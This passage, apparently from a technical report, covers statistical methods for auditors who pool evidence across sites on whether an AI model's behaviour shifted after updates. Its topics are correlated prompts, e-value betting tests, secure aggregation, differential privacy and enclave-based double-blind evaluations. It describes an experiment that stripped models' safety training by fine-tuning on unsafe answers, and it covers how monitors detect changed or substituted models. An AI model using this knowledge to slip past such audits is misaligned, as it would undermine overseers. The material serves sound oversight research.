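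A shift found at one site still needs investigation, because the cause could be a dangerous change in one domain or a fault like the one in Singapore's software. Another site could run some of the same prompts with its own set-up. If it also finds the shift, the first site's software probably did not cause it.

### When sites use the same prompts

Public test sets make it likely that several auditors will run the same prompts. Their results are then not independent, because a prompt that happens to show a change for one auditor will tend to show it for the others.

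Suppose m sites run the same I prompts on both versions. For each prompt, the score has a true change, which varies from prompt to prompt with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$. Each site also measures that change with its own error, of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, because the model's answers vary from run to run. The variance of the pooled difference is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{mI}.$$

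More sites reduce only the second term. The first shrinks only if the auditors add new prompts.

A centre that assumes the sites' results are independent divides both variance terms by m. The true variance is $1 + (m-1)r$ times the centre's estimate, where $r = \sigma^2_{\text{item}}/(\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}})$ is the correlation between two sites' results.

| Correlation r | Independent sites that ten are worth | False-alarm rate with ten sites | False-alarm rate with 100 sites |
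|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 15% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 31% | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 84% |

A false alarm here means the centre reports a change in the average over all prompts of this kind when there is none. If an update leaves the distribution of answers to every prompt unchanged, $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is zero and sharing prompts causes no false alarms. But an update can improve behaviour on some prompts and worsen it on others, with no change on average. If the chosen prompts include slightly too many of the worsened ones, every site will find the same apparent decline. For someone who cares only about these exact prompts, that decline is real and the first term is not an error.

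The correlation will be highest when the sites set the temperature to zero, since they then receive nearly identical answers. Some variation remains because of technical details such as how a provider groups requests, according to the guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The agentic exercise didn't measure r, but its results suggest that differences between prompts can matter a great deal. On the easier cybersecurity set, one model got the same result in all ten attempts on 34 of 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 40. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Repeating attempts cannot average out the error that comes from the choice of tasks, and neither can adding sites that use the same prompts.

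Per-item scores let the centre calculate the right standard error. Each site sends the change in score for every prompt, labelled with an agreed number so that it doesn't have to send the text. The centre averages the changes across sites for each of the I prompts, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by √I. This doesn't change the pooled difference, only its standard error. With ten sites and r = 0.3, a shift that seemed to be 3 standard errors is only 1.56, and its p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.12.

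If the sites can't send per-item scores, they can still report how many prompts they have in common. Let sites j and k run $I_j$ and $I_k$ prompts, of which $I_{jk}$ are the same. The covariance of their estimated shifts is

$$\frac{I_{jk}\,\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I_j I_k}.$$

The centre needs an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$, which a site can obtain by running each prompt several times on both versions. Without one, if the sites are equally precise and use identical prompts, the centre can use a single site's standard error. This controls false alarms but loses most of the benefit of pooling.

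Using different prompts at each site avoids the problem. With r = 0.3, ten sites that each run their own 400 prompts estimate the average as precisely as ten sites that all run the same set of about 1,480. A small common set is still useful for finding faults. If one site disagrees with the others on the common prompts, its set-up is suspect. If the sites agree on the common prompts but not on their own, the update has probably affected some kinds of prompt more than others.

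### What to agree on and report

The sites don't need identical set-ups, but each must hold its own fixed between versions. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does allow different prompts and settings when the aim is to measure the most a model can do. An auditor who does this should separately report the score change under the old settings, because the new settings may account for the rest of the difference.

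Sites also need a common rule for transcripts that are hard to score. In the agentic exercise, some annotators scored unclear cases as a pass or fail, while others marked them "not applicable". If a site removes such cases from its total, an update that causes more technical failures can change the measured rate of harmful behaviour.

With its summary, each site should report the model version, the provider, the version of its code, and settings such as temperature and output limits. The network recommends in its guide that evaluators record all of these and keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, agents or a model's propensity to behave in certain ways, which an audit for behaviour shifts may need most. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans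 further guidance, particularly on agents. Its members already agree that uncertainty estimates are critical, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes what evaluators should share among its open questions.

Some of the most useful extra numbers for comparing versions are each version's counts of answers that reached the length limit, runs that hit a technical error, transcripts the site left unscored, and cases in a random sample where the judge disagreed with people. Sites can report these counts in little space and without sharing transcripts. With a count of cut-off answers, the Singapore team might have found part of its problem before the three institutes exchanged their logs.

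## Can auditors pool evidence each time the model is updated?

A comparison between two versions soon goes out of date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that Nebius AI, which hosts models, makes changes regularly. Auditors who repeat the comparison after every update will accumulate false alarms unless they change the test. If they run a separate test at the 5% level after each of twelve harmless updates, with fresh prompts each time, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

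The same problem arises within a single comparison. Suppose the auditors add a batch of prompts, test all the results so far, and stop as soon as the difference is significant. With equal batches, the false-alarm rate is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. Each test is another opportunity for chance to push the difference past the threshold, and the auditors stop before seeing whether it falls back. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if there is no limit on the number of tests.

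Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on language-model judges. Running a z-test on a judge's most recent scores after every new result, a common way to monitor judges, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A Bonferroni correction would prevent the false alarms, but only if the auditors fixed the number of tests in advance, and they rarely know how many updates a model will get.

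### Betting that the model has changed

E-values let auditors check the evidence any number of times. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet against that hypothesis.

Suppose an auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each prompt whose result differs between the two versions. The auditor always stakes half of the current wealth on "pass to fail", so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If behaviour has not shifted, either direction of change is equally likely, so the multipliers average 1 and the auditor's expected wealth stays at one dollar.

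In an earlier example, eight prompts went from pass to fail and none went the other way. The auditor's wealth would grow to 1.5⁸, or 25.6. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits how often this can happen by luck. If $W_t$ is the wealth after t bets and the model has not changed, then

$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor reports a shift when the wealth reaches 20, which happens here at the eighth change. If behaviour has not shifted, every bet is fair, so the average wealth is at most 1 even if auditors stop on reaching 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would exceed 1. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt, pause when funding runs out, and resume months later.

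This freedom reduces power somewhat. For the same eight changes, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.004, while an e-value of 25.6 guarantees only a p-value of 0.039 or less.

### Learning what to bet on

Richter and colleagues use a neural network to choose the bets. Their test repeats four steps:

1. The auditor sends new prompts to both versions and scores each answer from 0 to 1. Call the baseline version's score b and the current version's score b′.
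2. A small network, the betting function φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The auditor has trained it only on earlier batches.
3. For each prompt, the auditor multiplies the wealth by $(1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b'))/e^{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the change the auditor is willing to tolerate.
4. If the wealth has reached 20, the auditor reports a shift. Otherwise, the auditor retrains φ on all the scores so far, to make the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) as large as possible, and takes the next batch.

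The pass/fail bet above is the special case where φ is ¼ for a pass and −¼ for a fail, and ε is 0. If the two versions behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average whatever the network has learned, because the auditor fixed φ before seeing the new scores. A badly trained network therefore makes the test less powerful but cannot increase the false-alarm rate.

The tolerance ε works similarly. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest difference in average φ that any network of the chosen type could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1.

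They tried the test on three open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. To undo the models' safety training, they trained each one on 50,000 unsafe answers, saving ten checkpoints during training. They compared the toxicity of each checkpoint's answers with that of the original model's. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts, often hundreds, for checkpoints that had changed more. Random noise in the toxicity scores slowed detection but did not lower the final detection rates.

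When each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds, the betting test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for up to 4,000 prompts. For two of the three models, a standard test repeated after every batch gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%). A test with a true rate of 5% would give at least 2 about a third of the time, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it than these results.

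When the test allowed a tolerance, ε, its results depended heavily on the size of ε. Richter and colleagues trained Llama on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its answers became more toxic. With ε set to the distance that a change in sampling settings produces, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected each version less often as ε approached that version's own distance from the original.

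For translation, the tolerance ε was set to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. But it found no difference between Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Adding examples raised the larger Llama's translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost to Aya's 0.123, so the tolerance was about as large as the difference between the two models. Choosing ε is also difficult because the estimated distance for heavily altered checkpoints kept rising as the network received more data.

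### Tests closer to deployed models

These experiments involved one auditor and models of at most 70 billion parameters. Newer sequential tests come closer to deployed systems, though they mostly address different problems. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether a company that resells access to a model secretly sends some requests to another. In simulated streams where 30% of replies came from a substitute, a betting test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and after about 68 when it was a different model. The test almost never detected a change in temperature within 200 queries. *SLICE* (2026) applies e-values to the same problem using 28,000 real replies per model and prompt, but it also simulates the substitution.

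Li's work is closer to an audit of a commercial model, except that the model under test is the judge. People label a fixed set of answers in advance, and the judge regularly rescores them. A betting-based test checks whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. Since the answers and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can change the gap. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the test detected the change in all 60 runs.

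Auditors who follow a model for months could use this method to tell whether the model or the judge has changed. Li runs one betting test on the labelled answers and another on the system's own scores. If the test on the labelled answers raises an alarm first, or soon after the other test does, Li concludes that the judge changed. With stricter grading instructions, which made the system look worse, this rule was right in 110 of 120 runs.

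Comparisons of a deployed model over a long period are rarer. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of GPT-4.1 after a year, using a single planned comparison instead of a sequential test. A joint test of nine differences in how the model treated groups of people gave a p-value of 0.005, but none of the nine was individually significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The original responses had no record of which model the provider had served, so identifying the model depended on the code used to collect them.

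### Carrying evidence from one update to the next

An auditor can keep betting with the same wealth after each update. Reaching 20 then means that at least one version since the start differed from the baseline. But harmless updates reduce the wealth. Suppose 16 prompts change their result over several harmless updates, eight in each direction. The wealth falls from 1 to 1.5⁸ × 0.5⁸, or about 0.10. If the next update is harmful, the auditor needs 14 changes from pass to fail to reach 20, whereas eight would have been enough with a wealth of 1. After 32 harmless changes, also evenly split, the auditor would need 19.

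One solution is to divide the initial dollar among the planned updates. With twelve updates, each version gets an account of 1/12 of a dollar, and the auditor reports a shift when the total across accounts reaches $20. Detecting a harmful update then takes 14 changes from pass to fail, however many harmless changes came before.

If nobody knows when changes happen, the auditor can use an e-detector, described in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). The e-detector starts a new bet with a fresh dollar at every time point, so some bet always begins close to the change. But the added money can make the total grow even without a shift, so e-detectors usually limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

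Auditors also need new answers from the baseline version for each update. If the baseline version fails a prompt by bad luck and the auditor reuses that answer in every later comparison, each later version will tend to look better on that prompt, and the bets will no longer be fair. An auditor who expects twelve updates should therefore collect enough baseline answers for all of them before the developer withdraws that version. Comparing each version only with its predecessor would avoid the need for answers from the original baseline, but ten changes just within the tolerance could add up to ten times ε.

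### Multiplying and averaging across sites

Each site can run its own betting test and send the centre its current wealth, one number per round. Vovk and Wang show that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value, and describe multiplying them as the counterpart of Fisher's method for p-values. If the e-values are dependent, for instance because the sites share prompts, the centre can average them instead of multiplying them.

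Even with independent sites, the product is not always the better choice. With a threshold of 20, the two rules can reach opposite conclusions.

| Rule | Ten sites with wealth of 1.5 each | One site with 500, nine with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 57.7 | 0.98 |
| Average | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Half the product plus half the average | 29.6 | 25.7 |

In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) proposed the combined rule in the last row and tested it on 250 simulated streams of scores. When 75% of the streams had changed, the product detected the shift within about 50 steps. When only about 1% had changed, the product failed to detect the shift in 1,000 steps, and the average detected it much faster. The combined rule nearly matched the better of the two in both cases, and did so again on a medical image classifier with ten groups of images.

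Li found that pooling topics can completely hide a change in one of them. A single betting process for all topics never detected a mild drop in quality on one topic, but separate processes for each topic did. Sites that cover several domains should therefore report their betting wealth separately for each domain.

Medical researchers have developed this approach for clinical trials. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with Covid-19 vaccines. The example starts with a one-euro bet that a vaccine is 50% effective, where the null hypothesis is that it is at most 30% effective. Each infection in the placebo group multiplies the money by 1.13, and each infection in the vaccinated group multiplies it by 0.81. The euro becomes about 118 million euros in the Pfizer/BioNTech trial, which had 162 infections in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, but only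 1.84 euros in the CureVac trial, which had 145 and 83. A conventional analysis of the CureVac trial had used up its permitted error rate, so researchers could not validly extend it. With e-values, the next trial can start from 1.84.

An audit site with an inconclusive result could pass on its evidence in the same way. The centre can look at the earlier results before deciding whether to recruit another site. According to *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), the guarantee for a product of trials holds whatever order the results arrive in, so independent sites can work at different speeds.

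*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that separate trials rarely test exactly the same null hypothesis. This is less of a problem for auditors who tolerate no change, because every site then tests the same claim, that the two versions behave identically. If each site sets its own tolerance, a combined alarm means only that the change at some site exceeded that site's tolerance.

Averages need an extra precaution if the centre checks them repeatedly. Suppose two sites use the same prompts and one runs ahead. Its results help predict what the slower site will see next, so the centre could stop just before the slower site's wealth falls. The average at that moment might not be a valid e-value. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) give an example from another setting, in which a stopping rule with extra information raised the mean e-value to 1.39,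 above the limit of 1. They repair such processes by using the highest wealth reached so far, discounted by a logarithmic factor. Sites that run shared prompts in the same rounds should avoid the problem, because the centre then can't use one site's results to predict another's.

### Sharing the betting function

Pooling one number per site keeps false alarms under control, but it can lose power when each site learns its betting function separately. If all sites use the same function, fixed in advance, they lose no power. Wealth is a product over prompts, so multiplying the sites' wealth gives exactly the wealth that one auditor with all the transcripts would have. For example, if eight sites each see one prompt go from pass to fail, each has a wealth of 1.5 and the product is again 25.6.

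When the sites don't know what to bet on, each must learn this from its own scores. The √m loss that Vuursteen and colleagues proved for combined p-values also applies to products and averages of e-values. No published experiment appears to have measured this loss with language models, so the table below gives calculations for the earlier Gaussian example, with ten sites, 20 scores and a pooled squared shift of 20. Typical wealth is the exponential of the average log wealth at the end of the audit. The sites that learn start with the right idea of the shift's size but have no information about its direction.

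| How the ten sites bet | Typical combined wealth |
|---|---|
| Each learns from its own scores | 1.6 |
| They share what they have learned after each of ten rounds | 17 |
| The centre bets using all the sites' vectors | 22 |
| They fix a direction in advance that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true shift | 1 |
| They fix a direction in advance that has a correlation of 0.7 with the true shift | 55 |
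| They fix the exact shift in advance | 22,000 |

Even the centre's wealth reaches 20 by the end of the audit only about half the time. The ordinary centralised test has 77.5% power on the same data, but auditors can look at the results only once.

Sharing the function recovers most of what the sites lose by learning separately. After each round, the sites could train the network from a common starting point and send its new parameters to the centre, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. The bets stay fair as long as the function depends only on data from completed rounds. The sites must synchronise their rounds and send many more numbers than if they shared only their wealth. Sharing doesn't help in the first round, so an audit with one large batch after each update would benefit less than one with many small batches.

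Fixing the function in advance needs no such exchange. The auditors could train it on open models that someone has deliberately made less safe, or on the effects of previous updates. If they expect more failures, they can agree on the pass/fail bet. But the table shows how much the test's performance depends on a good prediction. Across 20 scores, a random direction would typically have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true shift. In simulations by Vuursteen and colleagues, where each of 20 sites sent one number, using a shared random direction worked best for two behaviours, but summing the sites' squared lengths worked better for 10 or 20 behaviours.

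The auditors can combine approaches by having each site keep three accounts: one that uses a function fixed in advance, one that uses the shared function and one that uses the site's own function. If the sites are independent, the centre can multiply each kind of account across sites and average the three products. The result is still a valid e-value, and it is at least a third of the product from the best approach alone. Including each site's own function helps because a shift may take different forms at different sites, which a shared function could average away.

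## Do summaries keep transcripts private, and what does stronger privacy cost?

Auditors who pool evidence after every update send new numbers each time, and each number can reveal something about the underlying transcripts. Even a coarse summary isn't private by itself. Dubey and Huo note that the rounded p-values in their method have no formal privacy guarantee, and they did not measure how much information they leak.

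### How summaries leak

The simplest way a summary can reveal an individual result is through a small count. If a site reports its failures by category and ran only one prompt about nerve agents, "1 of 1" shows that the model answered that prompt. Overlapping questions can also reveal a single result. Suppose the centre asks for the number of failures among all 400 prompts, then among the 399 that don't mention a certain toxin. If the answers are 16 and 15, the prompt about the toxin produced a failure.

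If a site shares the averages of many features, someone who already has a transcript can sometimes tell whether it was one of the k transcripts averaged. Including a transcript pulls the average slightly towards it in every feature. If the d features are uncorrelated and their usual averages are known, the combined pull is √(d/k) times as large as the random variation. With 400 transcripts, this ratio is 0.22 for 20 scores, which is too small to notice, and 2.2 for the 2,000 random features of the earlier kernel test, which is often enough to tell that the transcript was included.

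That kernel test has another weakness. Each site sends its difference vector and 199 shuffled versions of it. Each vector is a sum over prompts, and shuffling swaps the version labels on some prompts, which reverses the sign of their contributions. If a site has 200 prompts or fewer and the centre knows which labels were swapped, it has enough equations to solve for each prompt's contribution. Keeping the swaps secret makes this harder.

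In medicine, a survival curve shows the share of patients still alive at each time after treatment. *Federated Survival Analysis with Node-Level Differential Privacy* (Veeraragavan and Nygård, 2025) cites earlier work showing that readers can reconstruct individual patients' events from published curves. In a group of ten patients who all stay in the study, each death lowers the curve by ten percentage points, so the curve shows the time of every death. Reconstruction is easiest when the group is small, the curve is finely drawn and the paper also gives the number of patients remaining. Reconstruction recovers times but not names, so identifying a patient takes outside knowledge. An auditor who published a similar curve of the time until an agent's first mistake would reveal how long each failed run lasted before its first mistake.

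### What each report exposes

How much a leak matters depends on what needs to stay private. Besides hazardous text and test items, a site may want to hide its own result, and a developer may want to hide how an unreleased model behaves.

| Report | Hazardous text | Test items | Site's own result | Developer's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict or p-value | Hidden | Hidden | Partly exposed | Whether behaviour changed |
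| Counts | Hidden | Hidden, unless counts are tiny or questions repeat | Exposed | Failure rates |
| Counts by category | Hidden | Topics exposed | Exposed | Where safeguards fail |
| Many feature means | Hidden | Guesses can be confirmed | Exposed | Style and content of typical answers |
| Per-item scores | Hidden | Exposed if others know the labels | Exposed | Which prompts cause failures |
| Transcripts | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Full outputs |

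Per-item scores contain no text, but they can still be dangerous. If the prompts are public jailbreaks, the scores show which ones work.

### Adding up counts without revealing them

Secure aggregation lets the centre learn a total without learning what each site contributed. Suppose three sites saw the current version fail 5, 9 and 4 times. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999. One adds it to its count and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.

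| Site | Failures | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 417 + 862 | 284 |
| B | 9 | − 417 + 305 | 897 |
| C | 4 | − 862 − 305 | 837 |

The three numbers sent add up to 2,018, which wraps round to 18, the true total. The secret numbers cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. On its own, Site A's 284 reveals nothing about the site's count, since every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely whatever that count was.

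Any test that uses only totals across sites keeps its full power when the sites mask their numbers. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test uses only the sum of the differences between observed and expected failures and the sum of the variances. In the earlier table of five sites, these were 20 and 28.80, and the centre would get the same statistic of 13.9 from masked numbers. Sites can also mask each entry of a vector. In the example with ten sites and 20 scores, the centre would add the masked vectors before squaring and keep the centralised test's 77.5% power.

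The sites have to trust each other not to help the centre. If sites B and C reveal their secret numbers, the centre can work out site A's count. If site C goes offline before sending its number, the others must reveal the numbers they shared with it or start again. The total itself can also reveal a site's count. With only two sites, each can subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. A centre that gets one total with a site and another without it can subtract one from the other to find that site's count.

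The centre also loses sight of individual sites. It can still test whether they agree, because Cochran's Q can be written as

$$Q = \sum_j \frac{\hat\delta_j^2}{s_j^2} - \frac{\left(\sum_j \hat\delta_j/s_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j 1/s_j^2},$$

which needs only three totals. In the GSM8K exercise, Q would still have shown that the three institutes disagreed, but not that Singapore's score was the odd one out. The largest change at any site is not a sum, so the centre cannot calculate it this way. Invented counts, like those from two of the 22 auditors in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, would also be harder to trace.

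### Revealing only the verdict

A developer might agree to let a regulator learn that a model's behaviour has shifted, but not how. Secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography, lets a server learn the result of a calculation and little else. *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (Kurri, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to hypothesis testing. In its setup, each site has one observation, and the centre should learn which hypothesis is true but almost nothing else about the underlying distribution.

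They proved that this can be impossible, even in simple cases, if the sites share no secret. Suppose the failure rate was 2% and may have moved to 1% or 3%, and the centre is allowed to learn that it moved but not in which direction. If it has moved, the centre can find out the direction by replacing a random half of the messages with fake ones, generated as if the failure rate were 1%. If the true rate is 3%, the mixture looks exactly like messages from sites with a rate of 2%, so the test reports no change. If the true rate is 1%, the mixture still looks like 1%, so the test reports a change.

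The sites can use one secret coin toss to hide from the centre whether the model got better or worse. If behaviour has not shifted, about half of the prompts whose results differ between the two versions go from pass to fail. Suppose a shift would make that share either 80% or 20%. The sites toss one coin for the whole group, keep the result from the centre, and on tails every site reports the opposite of what it saw. The centre is then equally likely to see 80% or 20% whichever way the model moved, so it can detect the shift but not its direction. The coin toss does not reduce the test's power, because a two-sided test gives the same p-value, 0.012, for 16 prompts out of 20 as for 4 out of 20.

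For more complicated hypotheses, Kurri and colleagues show how to turn any ordinary test that ignores the order of the observations into a secure one that makes no more errors. The secure test requires more communication. Its messages and secret key grow like n² bits for n pass/fail scores, and like n⁴ bits if each observation has four possible outcomes, as when a prompt can pass or fail on each version. For 2,000 prompts, n⁴ bits is about two terabytes, before any constant factor. The results are purely theoretical, and the protection disappears if one site gives the centre the key.

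### Hiding one prompt in noise

Cryptography hides the steps of a calculation but not what its result reveals. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result by adding random noise. A report satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set A of possible reports,

$$P(\text{report in } A \mid \text{data}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{report in } A \mid \text{other data}) + \delta.$$

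A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make a report at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1 times.

The usual way to meet this condition for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest change that one record could cause, called the sensitivity, divided by ε. In *Differentially private hypothesis testing in survival analysis*, Hung and Yu (2026) add such noise to test statistics for survival data and try the tests on simulated data.

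In the earlier five-site audit, each site ran 400 prompts on both versions, and the failure rate rose from 2% to 4%. Suppose each site reports its rise in failures, which is 8 on average. One prompt can contribute from −1 to +1, so replacing it changes the rise by at most 2, and the noise has a scale of 2/ε. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 4.8 for the chance variation in a site's rise. The next table gives the power of the pooled test if the centre allows for the noise.

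| ε | Each site adds noise | Noise added once, to the total |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Adding noise once is better, but it requires either a trusted party who sees the exact total or a secure protocol in which the sites generate the noise together. The centre must also include the noise in its standard error. If it ignored the noise from five sites with ε = 0.5, its false-alarm rate would be about 20% instead of 5%.

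Adding noise to every transcript's score weakens the test much more. A site could flip each pass/fail score with a probability of 27%, which gives ε = 1 for each transcript, but the pooled test's power would then be only 0.10. *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (Kent, Berrett and Yu, 2026) shows that, for scores with d categories and samples larger than d, a test needs d/ε² times as much data as one without noise, up to constants and logarithms. If each record's noise can depend on the noisy records before it, the factor falls to √d/ε². For 20 categories and ε = 1, these factors are 20 and 4.5. The paper's tests keep the false-alarm rate at its intended level by shuffling the version labels of the noisy records, which the centre can do without seeing the originals. But auditors are allowed to see their own transcripts, so they don't need to add noise before calculating a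 total.

### How privacy changes the detection threshold

The cost of privacy also depends on how many sites share the data. Cai, Chakraborty and Vuursteen (2024), in *Federated Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing with Differential Privacy Constraints*, studied changes that form a curve, such as a change in the failure rate over a long conversation. Each site's report has to hide any single run. Let s measure how smooth the curve is. If the sites have a shared random seed and ε is at least √(m/n), the squared detection threshold is, up to logarithms,

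$$\rho^2 \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\frac{4s}{4s+1}} + \min\left\{\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{n^{3/2}\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{2s}{2s+1}},\ \left(\frac{\sqrt m}{n}\right)^{\frac{4s}{4s+1}}\right\}.$$

The term before the plus sign is the threshold of the centralised test. The two terms in the braces correspond to different reports from the sites. For the term with ε, each site rotates its vector using the shared seed and sends some of the coordinates with noise added. For the term without ε, each site sends a noisy version of its vector's squared length. Hiding one run in that single number takes little noise, so the loss comes from squaring at the sites rather than from privacy.

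For ten sites, 8,000 runs and s = 1, privacy raises the detection threshold only slightly when ε is above about 0.2. The threshold rises as ε falls from 0.2 to 0.05, stays level down to 0.035, then rises again. It stays level because reporting squared lengths works better in that range. If one auditor held all 8,000 runs, privacy would have little effect on the threshold for any ε above about 0.011. These values of ε show only the pattern, because for 8,000 runs the logarithmic factors in the proof can multiply the squared threshold by more than 500. Without a shared seed, the threshold is higher for some values of ε. The seed can be public because each site draws its privacy noise separately.

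Hiding single runs doesn't hide a site's overall result. Vuursteen (2024), in *Optimal Private and Communication Constraint Distributed Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions*, considered a stricter guarantee, under which a site's report would look much the same whatever its whole dataset contained. The test asks whether answers are spread evenly over d categories. With a shared seed and ε no greater than 1, the sites need more data than the centralised test by a factor of about

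$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ if } \varepsilon \ge \sqrt{d/m}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if } \varepsilon \text{ is smaller}.$$

For ten sites and 20 categories, √(d/m) is 1.4, so the factor is √m/ε. The sites need about 3.2 times as much data with ε = 1 and 6.3 times as much with ε = 0.5. At about ε = 0.32 they need ten times as much, and one site testing alone without noise would do equally well. These figures again omit constants and logarithms. The proof also requires many more than 360,000 runs per site in this example, which is far more than most audits have.

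### Noise that causes false alarms

Veeraragavan and Nygård tested a private method on the records of 228 lung cancer patients. They divided the patients among three sites in three ways, ranging from an even split to 90%, 5% and 5%. Each site added noise to its survival curve and smoothed the result with one of four methods, and the centre combined the curves. The researchers then used a standard test to compare the combined curve with the exact curve for all the patients. Both curves came from the same patients, so any significant difference was a false alarm. The table shows the range of false-alarm rates across the 12 combinations of split and smoothing method, each repeated 100 times.

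| ε | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 32% |
| 1 | 10% to 69% |
| 2 | 53% to 93% |
| 5 | 75% to 97% |

Veeraragavan and Nygård say in their abstract that the false-alarm rate is below 15% when ε is 0.5 or more, but their own results contradict this. Noise explains the false alarms at ε = 0.1, but not why they became more common again as the noise shrank, so another step must have distorted the data. One possible cause is that the centre ran the test on artificial patient records generated from the noisy curves.

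The noise also looks too small for the promised protection. It is scaled on the assumption that one patient changes the curve at a single point, by at most 1/92. But the smallest sites had about 11 patients, so one death there would lower the curve by about 1/11 or more and keep it lower at every later time.

Auditors can check for this kind of fault before they use a private method. They can randomly split the baseline version's transcripts in half and run the whole procedure on the two halves many times. The procedure should report a shift in about 5% of runs.

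### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave would let auditors run the centralised test without showing anyone their transcripts. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The auditors would proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the code for the test and on what it may release, such as a verdict.
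2. One of them starts the enclave, and its chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. Each auditor checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed code, then uploads encrypted transcripts.
4. The enclave scores all the transcripts, runs the test, releases the verdict and shuts down.

No published trial appears to have pooled several auditors' transcripts in this way. Trials so far have used enclaves to keep one auditor's prompts from a developer and the developer's model from the auditor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) points out that many earlier proposals protected only the developer. In a 2024 trial, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used software from OpenMined, a non-profit. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that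 both sides had to approve the code and that the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was loaded. But the model, GPT-2, and the test, a set of biology questions, were both already public.

The first trials with real confidential data came in 2026. Google DeepMind announced them on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The two evaluations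 were separate, and the technical report gives no scores.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. Users of an enclave must trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude, and that the software inside has no flaws. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge several gaps in the trial. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to approved operations. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint, so hiding AVERI's prompts from Google depended partly on trusting Google.

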